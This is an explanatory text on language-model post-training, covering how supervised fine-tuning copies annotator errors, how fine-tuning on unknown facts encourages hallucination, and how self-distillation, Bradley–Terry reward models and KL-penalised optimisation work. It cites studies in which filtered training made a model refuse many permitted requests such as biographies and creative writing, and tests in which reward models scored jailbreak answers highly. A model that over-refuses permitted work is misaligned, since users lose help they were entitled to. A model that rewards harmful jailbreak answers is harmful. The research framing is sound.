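The last model is almost always right and usually gives the clearest explanation, but SFT would train it back towards the annotators' 60/20/20 split. A model that never gave answer C would have an infinite loss, because one annotator in five writes it.

A model that copies mistakes of this kind makes the same sorts of errors as the people who wrote the demonstrations, about as often as they do. To look for copied mistakes, the developer can have someone check a sample of demonstrations, then compare the errors found with the model's errors on similar new prompts. More demonstrations from the same people would help the model imitate them more closely but wouldn't correct these mistakes, so at some point there is little reason to buy more.

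Real training data seldom has many answers to one prompt, so the model learns the proportions from related prompts. If it trains on a small set for too long, it may memorise the single answer attached to each prompt. If the software always picked the most probable of the three answers, it would return A every time, which would remove the errors but also the clearer explanation. Where the most common answer is a misconception, the model would repeat it every time, so shared mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones.

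### Facts the model does not know

A correct demonstration can still teach a model the wrong lesson. A cardiologist writing a demonstration draws on everything she knows, including drug trials that the model may not have learned about in pretraining. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk on RLHF that imitation is not enough to prevent hallucination, in which a model fluently presents falsehoods as fact. The worry is that when a demonstration contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training rewards the model for making a claim it has no basis for, and it may learn to do this in general. Conversely, if an annotator writes "I don't know" where the model has learned the answer, training teaches it to withhold such answers. Guidelines can't prevent either error because annotators can't see what a particular model has learned.

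In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then trained copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

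The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did no measurable harm. With longer training, it learned them and its accuracy on other questions fell. Across all the training runs, Gekhman and colleagues fitted this relation, in percentage points:

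accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of training set)

On test questions that the base model had reliably answered, a version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end of training. A version trained only on well-known facts still scored 98.4% at the end. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

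They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a training set where half the facts were unknown. At the early stopping point, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 43.0% for the model trained on the original answers. But it answered only 58.7% of questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to about 36%. The share it got wrong also fell, from 57% to about 22%. Whether this is better overall depends on how harmful wrong answers are.

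In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer Qwen and Llama models. After they trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues, unlike Schulman, conclude that new facts mainly overwrite similar old ones. They trained models on invented places and the countries they were said to be in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both sets gave the model equal practice in stating facts it had not known, so a general habit of guessing should have done equal damage. With a million invented facts, the model's score on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and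 by at most 4 after training on the codes. In a smaller test, names that mixed realistic and random parts caused an intermediate drop. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence of another spillover, in which names from newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

This experiment does not refute Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly, but Schulman's worry applies at least as much to questions the model could never answer and should decline. A model might also learn to guess about places with strange codes without guessing about Milan.

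Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to ordinary post-training. They took 3,468 prompts with crowd-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset and used a stronger model to divide each answer into separate claims. For every claim that required knowledge, the stronger model wrote five questions, and a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters answered each one twice. The base model could recall about 79% of the claims consistently. The researchers removed the rest, rewrote the answers without them and trained the base model on the result. They then asked it for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia:

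| Answers used for training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original crowd-written answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers to factual prompts | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Crowd-written answers, unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Removing the unknown claims made the model's statements more reliable, but the model refused half the biography requests and gave about half as many supported facts. It also became too cautious elsewhere, refusing 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Using the base model's own answers did not help, because a model's unaided answers include claims it made up.

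In a more controlled comparison, Becker and colleagues varied only which claims they kept. Each of three training sets had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals to the same prompts. With only known claims, the trained model refused to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. With half the claims unknown, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. With only unknown claims, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. Refusals therefore probably don't teach a model to decline if the other demonstrations show it answering without knowledge. This supports Schulman's argument more directly than the loss of old facts does. However, the answers in the three sets also differed somewhat in length, and the comparison covers one small model.

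Later training can repair some of this. Olmo 3's developers released versions of the model from each stage, and Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on them. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write 9 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After preference training, it refused 200, and the supported share rose to 45.7%. The developers used different data at each stage, so preference training as a method may account for only part of the improvement.

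### Errors that lead to more errors

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the annotator's partial answer, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake puts the model in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trace the standard account of these compounding errors to 2011 research on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues.

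In the worst case, a model that leaves the demonstrated path never gets back. If it leaves with probability 0.001 at each token, on average about 5 tokens of a 100-token answer will be off the path, and about 19 of a 200-token answer. Doubling the length therefore nearly quadruples the number of tokens off the path. Real models often recover, but a developer who suspects this problem can check whether errors become more frequent towards the end of long answers.

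The problem also affects the summer question. Once the model has written "The Earth's orbit is an oval", it will almost certainly finish answer C, because every demonstration that began this way ended with the Earth close to the Sun. No annotator began an answer this way and then corrected it. Review makes such examples even rarer, since a reviewer would normally delete the false start.

### Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

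An expert's demonstration contains new content in a style unfamiliar to the model, and the developer often wants the model to learn only the content. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that training on the unfamiliar style causes forgetting. Learning tokens to which the model assigns a low probability requires larger changes to its parameters than learning likely ones, and these changes disrupt abilities it already had.

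Several research groups therefore use the model to adapt the demonstration, which is called self-distillation. In the simplest version, the model reads the expert's answer and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewrite. *RAFT* (2026) does this and filters the rewrites for meaning, following a method Yang and colleagues published in 2024.

Shenfeld and colleagues avoid a fixed rewrite. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the same model in two roles:

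1. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the prompt and the expert's demonstration, with an instruction to give a response of its own. It computes the probabilities it would assign to each next token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student thus trains on its own partial answers, including those with mistakes, which directly addresses compounding errors. SFT reduces the divergence from the annotators to the model, while SDFT reduces a divergence between the model without the demonstration and the model with it. SDFT therefore no longer aims to reproduce the expert's exact wording. This helps when the wording is incidental, but it is a drawback for text such as a contract clause, where the exact wording matters.

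Shenfeld and colleagues tested the teacher on a tool-use task with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. The model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with the demonstration in view. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in each, which suggests it was not merely copying. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. The researchers report that SDFT beat SFT on new skills and new facts, with less forgetting, and that one model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones.

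Zhu and colleagues, who were developing a rival method, got much worse results from SDFT. They tested four models on four tasks, and SDFT's average accuracy was lower than SFT's for every model, by about 2 points for one Qwen model and 29 for Llama 3.1. They used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for every method, and these settings may have suited SDFT badly, since the Llama model did worse after SDFT than before it.

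SDFT had more trouble with facts that were new to the model. Zhu and colleagues trained three models on questions about news from after their pretraining and tested them on more such questions. They also gave the models five general tests:

| Model | News accuracy after SFT | News accuracy after SDFT | General tests before training | General tests after SFT | General tests after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
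| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.8% | 10.3% | 64.4 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 7.8% | 62.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 5.8% | 66.0 | 60.5 | 65.1 |

SDFT preserved more of the models' general ability, but largely because it taught them little. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's answers. A student that knows nothing about an event writes a wrong answer, and the teacher can then only give probabilities for continuing that wrong answer. Shenfeld and colleagues did report success in teaching new facts, about natural disasters in 2025, so the results may differ because of the models or training data.

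In the method Zhu and colleagues prefer, the model again trains on the expert's text. The teacher still sees the demonstration, but it supplies probabilities for each token of the demonstrated answer, so a reasonable alternative word keeps some of its probability. Average accuracy on the four tasks was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than with SFT, and accuracy on the news questions was roughly the same. Zhu and colleagues call the reduction in forgetting modest.

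Kaplan and colleagues use the name self-distillation for a different method. They train on the original answers and penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, saved once it has learned the question format. In their test with short facts, the penalty cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned only slightly fewer new facts than without the penalty. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar penalty on the news questions, but for moving away from the untrained model, and all but the weakest setting held back learning. The use of different earlier versions may explain the different results, but neither group tested the other's setup.

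*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) offers a compromise for tasks the model cannot yet do. The model writes an answer and, if it is wrong, uses the expert's reference to correct it with as few changes as possible. An automatic checker must accept the result before it becomes training data. On three tasks, this method taught the model about as much as SFT and caused much less forgetting. When the model cannot correct its answer, the method produces no training data, but a stronger model can make the correction instead.

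This method is limited because developers most often hire experts in fields that lack such a checker. Without one, rewriting does little to stop the model from copying mistakes. A model that restates answer C in its own words will often repeat, just as fluently, the claim that the Earth moves closer to the Sun.

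## Ranking outputs and fitting a reward model

Unlike a demonstration, a comparison can mark answer C, the false explanation of summer, as worse than answer A. The usual reason for collecting comparisons, according to Lambert, is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. An annotator who would have written the plain answer A can still see that B explains the seasons more clearly.

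### Collecting comparisons

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give one of the fullest public accounts of this work. For each comparison behind Meta's chat model:

1. An annotator wrote a prompt.
2. Two variants of the current model answered it, with different settings for how random the sampling was, so that the answers would differ.
3. The annotator chose the better answer according to written criteria.
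4. The annotator recorded whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure").

When annotators judge every reply in a conversation, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose. People who write a prompt may favour answers that agree with them. Lambert mentions the question, inspired by John Schulman, of whether someone else should do the judging. That is hard to arrange in a live conversation because the prompt writer would have to wait for the judge after every reply.

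Meta showed only two answers per prompt so that its annotators would cover as many different prompts as possible. OpenAI's longer InstructGPT rankings gave more pairs per prompt, but the pairs from one ranking are not independent judgments. If an annotator ranking answers A, B and C misreads A, both pairs that include A may be wrong.

A program can create some comparisons without an annotator. It can pair a math answer that matches the answer key with one that does not, or a poem that follows an instruction about its first letters with a poem written without that instruction.

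### Ratings, forced choices and ties

Annotators can also rate each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5. A rating can show that both answers are poor, which a ranking can't. But ratings from different people are hard to combine, since one person's 3 may be another's 4 even when both prefer the same answer. Lambert reports that developers usually train on rankings and keep any ratings as extra information. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset, ratings were turned into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

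A developer can instead train a model to predict the ratings themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give separate scores for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Someone then has to decide how much each quality counts, which annotators do themselves when they compare outputs.

Meta's scale required annotators to choose a preferred output. This captures slight preferences that they might otherwise not bother to report, but it also records guesses when they have no preference. Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, has let users call a tie, which avoids those guesses. However, the standard training method doesn't use ties, so developers often pay for these judgements and then leave them out.

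Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, combine the two approaches. Their dataset, which the chip company NVIDIA released, has 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could also mark that neither answer was valid, and a single such mark removed the pair. The researchers kept the three closest scores and averaged them. If the average rounded to zero, indicating a tie, they left the pair out of reward-model training.

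### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

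The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. To fit the scores, the developer minimises this loss over all the pairs, where the annotator chose y_c and rejected y_r:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

| Lead of the higher-scored answer | Chance that an annotator prefers it | Loss if the annotator did | Loss if the annotator chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
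| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose annotators compare the three answers about summer, and B, the one with the torch, beats the plain answer A in 73% of comparisons, while A beats the false answer C in 88%. The loss is smallest when B scores log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, above A, and A scores log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, above C. If we set C's score at 0, A scores about 2 and B about 3.

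In the earlier example, B and C each made up 20% of the demonstrations, so SFT trained the model to produce them equally often. The comparisons ranked B highest and C lowest. About one annotator in eight preferred C to A, but the reward model still gives C the lowest score instead of favoring it one time in eight. Comparisons can therefore correct a mistake that a minority of annotators make. But if most annotators believed that summer came from the Earth's distance to the Sun, C would score higher than A.

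The model also predicts the result of a comparison that nobody has made. With a score gap of 3, B should beat C 95% of the time. If B won only 80% of those comparisons, no set of three scores could match all the results, and training would produce scores that fit them only approximately.

Unanimous choices cause a different problem. If every annotator prefers A to C, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so the scores can drift apart without limit. Developers control this partly by stopping training early. Touvron and colleagues made a single pass through their data because longer training had led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones.

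### Building the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score instead of a probability for each possible next token. Touvron and colleagues started from versions of the chat model so that the reward model would contain the same learned information. They worried that a mismatch in this information could lead the reward model to score hallucinations too highly.

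A reward model's performance depends a good deal on the model it is trained from. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known winner. Within a given size range, the best alternative scored 3% to 14% higher than the usual choice, a Llama 3 model. They also compared versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model from different stages of training. A reward model built on the base model scored 72.9, and one built on the version after Tülu 3's SFT scored 84.2. Starting from versions with further preference training lowered the score by 3% to 5%. Demonstrations may therefore improve the reward model as well as the policy, although people did not write all of the SFT data in this comparison.

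### What the scores cannot express

Only differences between scores affect the loss, so scores of 103, 102 and 100 would fit the summer comparisons as well as 3, 2 and 0. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the data does not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. An answer about summer and an answer about tax law may not be equally good even if both score 2.

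The top-ranked answer may still be bad, because annotators only compare it with the other answers shown. In Meta's safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of the pairs, they chose a preferred answer even though both were unsafe.

A recorded choice leaves out the annotator's reasons. This was already a problem with the two answers about the blue sky, and it matters more when an annotator has to balance several aims. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks a chatbot for health advice. An annotator could prioritise accuracy, referral to a doctor or reassurance, and each priority favours a different reply. Because the record doesn't show which priority led to the choice, it gives little guidance when the next pair of replies balances these aims differently.

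Averaging also hides disagreement. B's 73% could mean that every annotator usually prefers B but sometimes doesn't, or that 73% of annotators always prefer B and the rest never do. Both cases produce the same scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders answers by their average chance of beating the others. The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer but doesn't measure how much the choice matters to them.

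Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80% of users, who each lose 1 unit of benefit, and helps the other 20%, who each gain 20. Including it then benefits users by 3.2 units on average. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so the reward model scores the answer that includes it about 1.4 lower. They also proved that no method based only on such comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

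A majority can also outvote experts. If one annotator in five knows enough to notice a dangerous dose in a fluent answer and the other four prefer that answer, it wins 80% of comparisons. The expert's judgment counts the same as anyone else's when the pooled dataset doesn't record who made each one. Random mistakes do less harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if such mistakes affect all answers alike, the reward model's scores normally rank the answers by their average benefit.

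Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case in which the developer had caused the disagreement. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half of the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

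| Comparisons used for training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often helpful in the narrow sense, so the model trained on all the data favoured the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced how often the model favoured harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

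### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta dealt with the same conflict by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Annotators had separate instructions for each, and on safety prompts they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. In all, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's public dataset.

Helpfulness comparisons still made up about 10% of the safety model's training data. They especially improved its accuracy when both answers were safe and had to be ranked on other grounds.

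Touvron and colleagues also used the strength of each preference. They subtracted a margin m from the difference in scores, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

If A leads C by 1 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin improved the helpfulness model, mainly on pairs where one answer was clearly better. Wang and colleagues later used a scaled loss, which gives stronger preferences more weight, because earlier work at NVIDIA had found that it worked better than a margin.

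Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch to test whether the reward models agreed with the annotators:

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
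| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

The safety model did little better than chance on near-ties, and its overall accuracy of 64.5% implies that a large share of the pairs were close. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear pairs matter most for training, which is reasonable because ranking a near-tie the wrong way does the user little harm. Training separate models seems to have mattered mainly for helpfulness. The helpfulness model did almost as well as the safety model on safety pairs, but the safety model was poor at judging helpfulness. The two models were trained on different mixtures of data, which may explain part of this difference.

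Accuracy was still rising with more comparisons when Meta stopped collecting them.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

A reward model can't reliably predict a choice that the annotator would not repeat. *Llama 2* reports that annotators also agreed with one another less when two responses were close in quality, so some of the reward model's errors on those pairs probably reflect noise in the labels.

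*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own preference judgments. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

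The sample is too small to settle much. If the 75 judgements are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The scale also allowed ties, so some of the 24 changes may have been to "about the same". If all 24 were reversals and each choice was an independent draw, a perfect model of these people could have predicted at most 80% of their choices. Experts checking facts may be more consistent, because whether a proof is correct is less a matter of taste than whether an answer should mention someone's personal life.

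Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement between different people. HelpSteer3-Preference scores 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering, which removes disagreement by design. Suppose five people score a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filtering keeps only the three closest scores, 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records that the second answer is better. Dropping the other two scores improves the label only if the people who gave them were wrong.

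### Why a reward model goes out of date

The reward model is trained on answers that annotators have compared, but it is used to score new answers from the policy. Suppose that training succeeds and the policy starts to answer most science questions with a torch, as in answer B. The old comparisons favored a torch over a plain explanation, but they may include no pair in which both answers use the torch and one gets the seasons wrong. Without such pairs, the reward model's scores for these answers would be guesses, and further training would reinforce the wrong guesses along with the right ones.

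Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes, so they gathered new comparisons from the latest Llama 2 chat model before each round of training. They trained five successive versions this way.

Comparisons of other models' answers can still be useful. Meta mixed public datasets into its own and saw no harm. Wang and colleagues improved Llama 3.3 using reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, whose answers came from 17 other models that were popular in August 2024. Fresh comparisons matter most for errors that older models did not make.

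### What specialist comparisons contributed

HelpSteer3-Preference is also useful for evaluating expert data, because Wang and colleagues set different requirements for the annotators of different parts of it. More than 6,400 people took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. The requirements for the general part were less strict.

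A reward model trained only on the 4,918 science and mathematics samples scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, a test that pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. A model trained only on the 18,638 general samples scored 77.1%. On JudgeBench, which also tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer, the first model scored 68.9% and the second 69.7%. The specialists' data did about as well with roughly a quarter of the samples, so each specialist judgement may have helped more. But the two groups judged different prompts, and extra data of one kind may bring little improvement after the first few thousand samples.

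A reward model trained only on the software engineers' data did surprisingly badly on code, scoring 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions caused this. They had told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the test counts only correctness. Experts follow the instructions when they compare answers, so a reward model can learn from their comparisons to prefer tidy code without learning to find bugs.

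Length had a similar effect. A reward model trained on the English parts preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual part, it fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The best one scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4% for the best Bradley–Terry model. Averaging over 32 critiques raised its score to 85.5%. A single critique took more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley–Terry score, and the researchers considered the method much less practical for RLHF.

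NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained partly on HelpSteer3 data, and its *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses another to compare every pair of answers that the policy samples for a prompt. Eight answers would need 28 comparisons, each with written reasoning. The extra computation may not be worthwhile for small reward models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that gave only a score did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

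### Testing a reward model before using it

Training a policy against a reward model is expensive, so developers want a cheaper way to test the reward model first. By 2024, the original RewardBench no longer worked well as such a test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One part of the test uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap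 between the two groups than the spread among the correct answers. The summer scores would pass, because the correct answers A and B differ by 1 and the lower of them leads C by 2.

The best model in their published results, Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

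These scores measure correctness and compliance more than anyone's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) and *UXBench Pro* (2026) object that such tests overlook differences between users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that Skywork models from the same family predicted only 58.8% of participants' strong preferences on average. Tests for professional fields are also appearing, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for legal answers.

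How well a reward model's test score predicts its usefulness depends on how the developer uses it. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 answers to each question and let each of 113 reward models pick the best. The quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Suitable reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised its average on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60.3, the average of a version trained on the same comparisons without a reward model. The benefit of a better reward model levelled off here, although Touvron and colleagues had expected any improvement to carry over to the policy if all else stayed equal.

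Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped the policy. They started from a different post-trained model than the policy did, even though both starting models came from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts.

Wang and colleagues' own training runs show a similar mismatch. They trained Llama 3.3 against three reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts:

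| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.3 as released) | – | – | 62.4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Earlier NVIDIA reward model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy of the three. Each run used the prompts from its reward model's training data. The multilingual run therefore trained mostly on other languages, which may explain much of the difference.

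Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. A laboratory that has paid experts for comparisons can do this by keeping the data, fitting a new reward model from each new policy, and adding comparisons where the new policy's answers have changed.

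## Optimising against the reward model

A developer can use a trained reward model's scores to choose among several answers from the same policy, or to train the policy to write high-scoring answers. In both cases, high-scoring answers become more common, so errors in the scores can affect many answers outside the comparisons that caused them.

### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the answer with the highest score becomes the output.

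In the summer example, the model after SFT gives the plain answer A 60% of the time, the clearer answer B 20% and the false answer C 20%. The reward model scores them 2, 3 and 0. Best-of-n returns B if any sample is B, and returns C only if every sample is C. With four samples, it returns B 59% of the time, A 41% and C 0.2%. With sixteen, it returns B 97% of the time.

Every request then requires n answers instead of one, and each further improvement takes more additional answers than the last. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of the selected answers from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, assuming that no two answers tie. Four samples give a divergence of 0.64, a thousand give 5.9 and 60,000 give only 10. Developers who want a large change or have many users usually train the policy instead.

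### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Training needs a fixed point of comparison, called the reference model. It is usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and the policy starts out identical to it. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer y to a prompt x.
2. The reward model gives the answer a score, r(x, y).
3. The software subtracts a penalty, β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty.
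4. An algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy to make answers with a high remaining score more likely.

The penalty is positive for answers that the policy now gives more often than the reference model did, and negative for answers it gives less often. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in step 3 is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. The policy that training aims for is therefore the one that maximises

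average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The reference model's probability for each answer is multiplied by the exponential of the answer's score divided by β. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the summer question with β = 1:

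| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Exponential of score | Product | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 60% | 2 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 51% |
| B, clearer | 20% | 3 | 20.09 | 4.02 | 46% |
| C, false | 20% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2% |

Training stops at these values because all three answers now have the same score after the penalty, and the policy would gain nothing by moving probability between them. B is now 2.3 times as likely as it was, so its penalty is log 2.3, or 0.84, and its score falls from 3 to 2.16. A has become slightly less likely, so its penalty is negative and its score rises from 2 to 2.16. C's score rises from 0 to 2.16 for the same reason.

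A weaker penalty gives the scores more influence over the policy. At β = 0.5, the policy produces A 29% of the time, B 71% and C 0.2%.

Scores for different prompts are not comparable, but this does not matter here. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt multiplies all the products by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor.

The formula can only reweight what the reference model already does. An answer with a probability of one in a million would have to score about 14β higher than every other answer before the policy gave it half the time. In practice, training might never sample that answer, and so would have no score with which to reinforce it.

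### Imitation and optimisation

SFT trains a model to give each answer as often as the annotators write it. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Optimisation at β = 1 instead multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other. Annotators prefer B to A by odds of 2.7 to 1, so training makes B 2.7 times as common relative to A as it was before. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is the square of those odds, 7.4. A modest majority among annotators can therefore produce a large majority in the model's answers.

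In the example so far, this has removed an error, but the same arithmetic can also amplify one. Suppose C's fluency fools the annotators, and they prefer C to B in 73% of comparisons and to A in 88%. The reward model then gives C a score of 4.

| Method | Share of C when it scores 0 | Share of C when it scores 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 20% | 20% |
| Penalised training, β = 1 | 2% | 56% |
| Best of 4 | 0.2% | 59% |
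| Penalised training, β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 84% |
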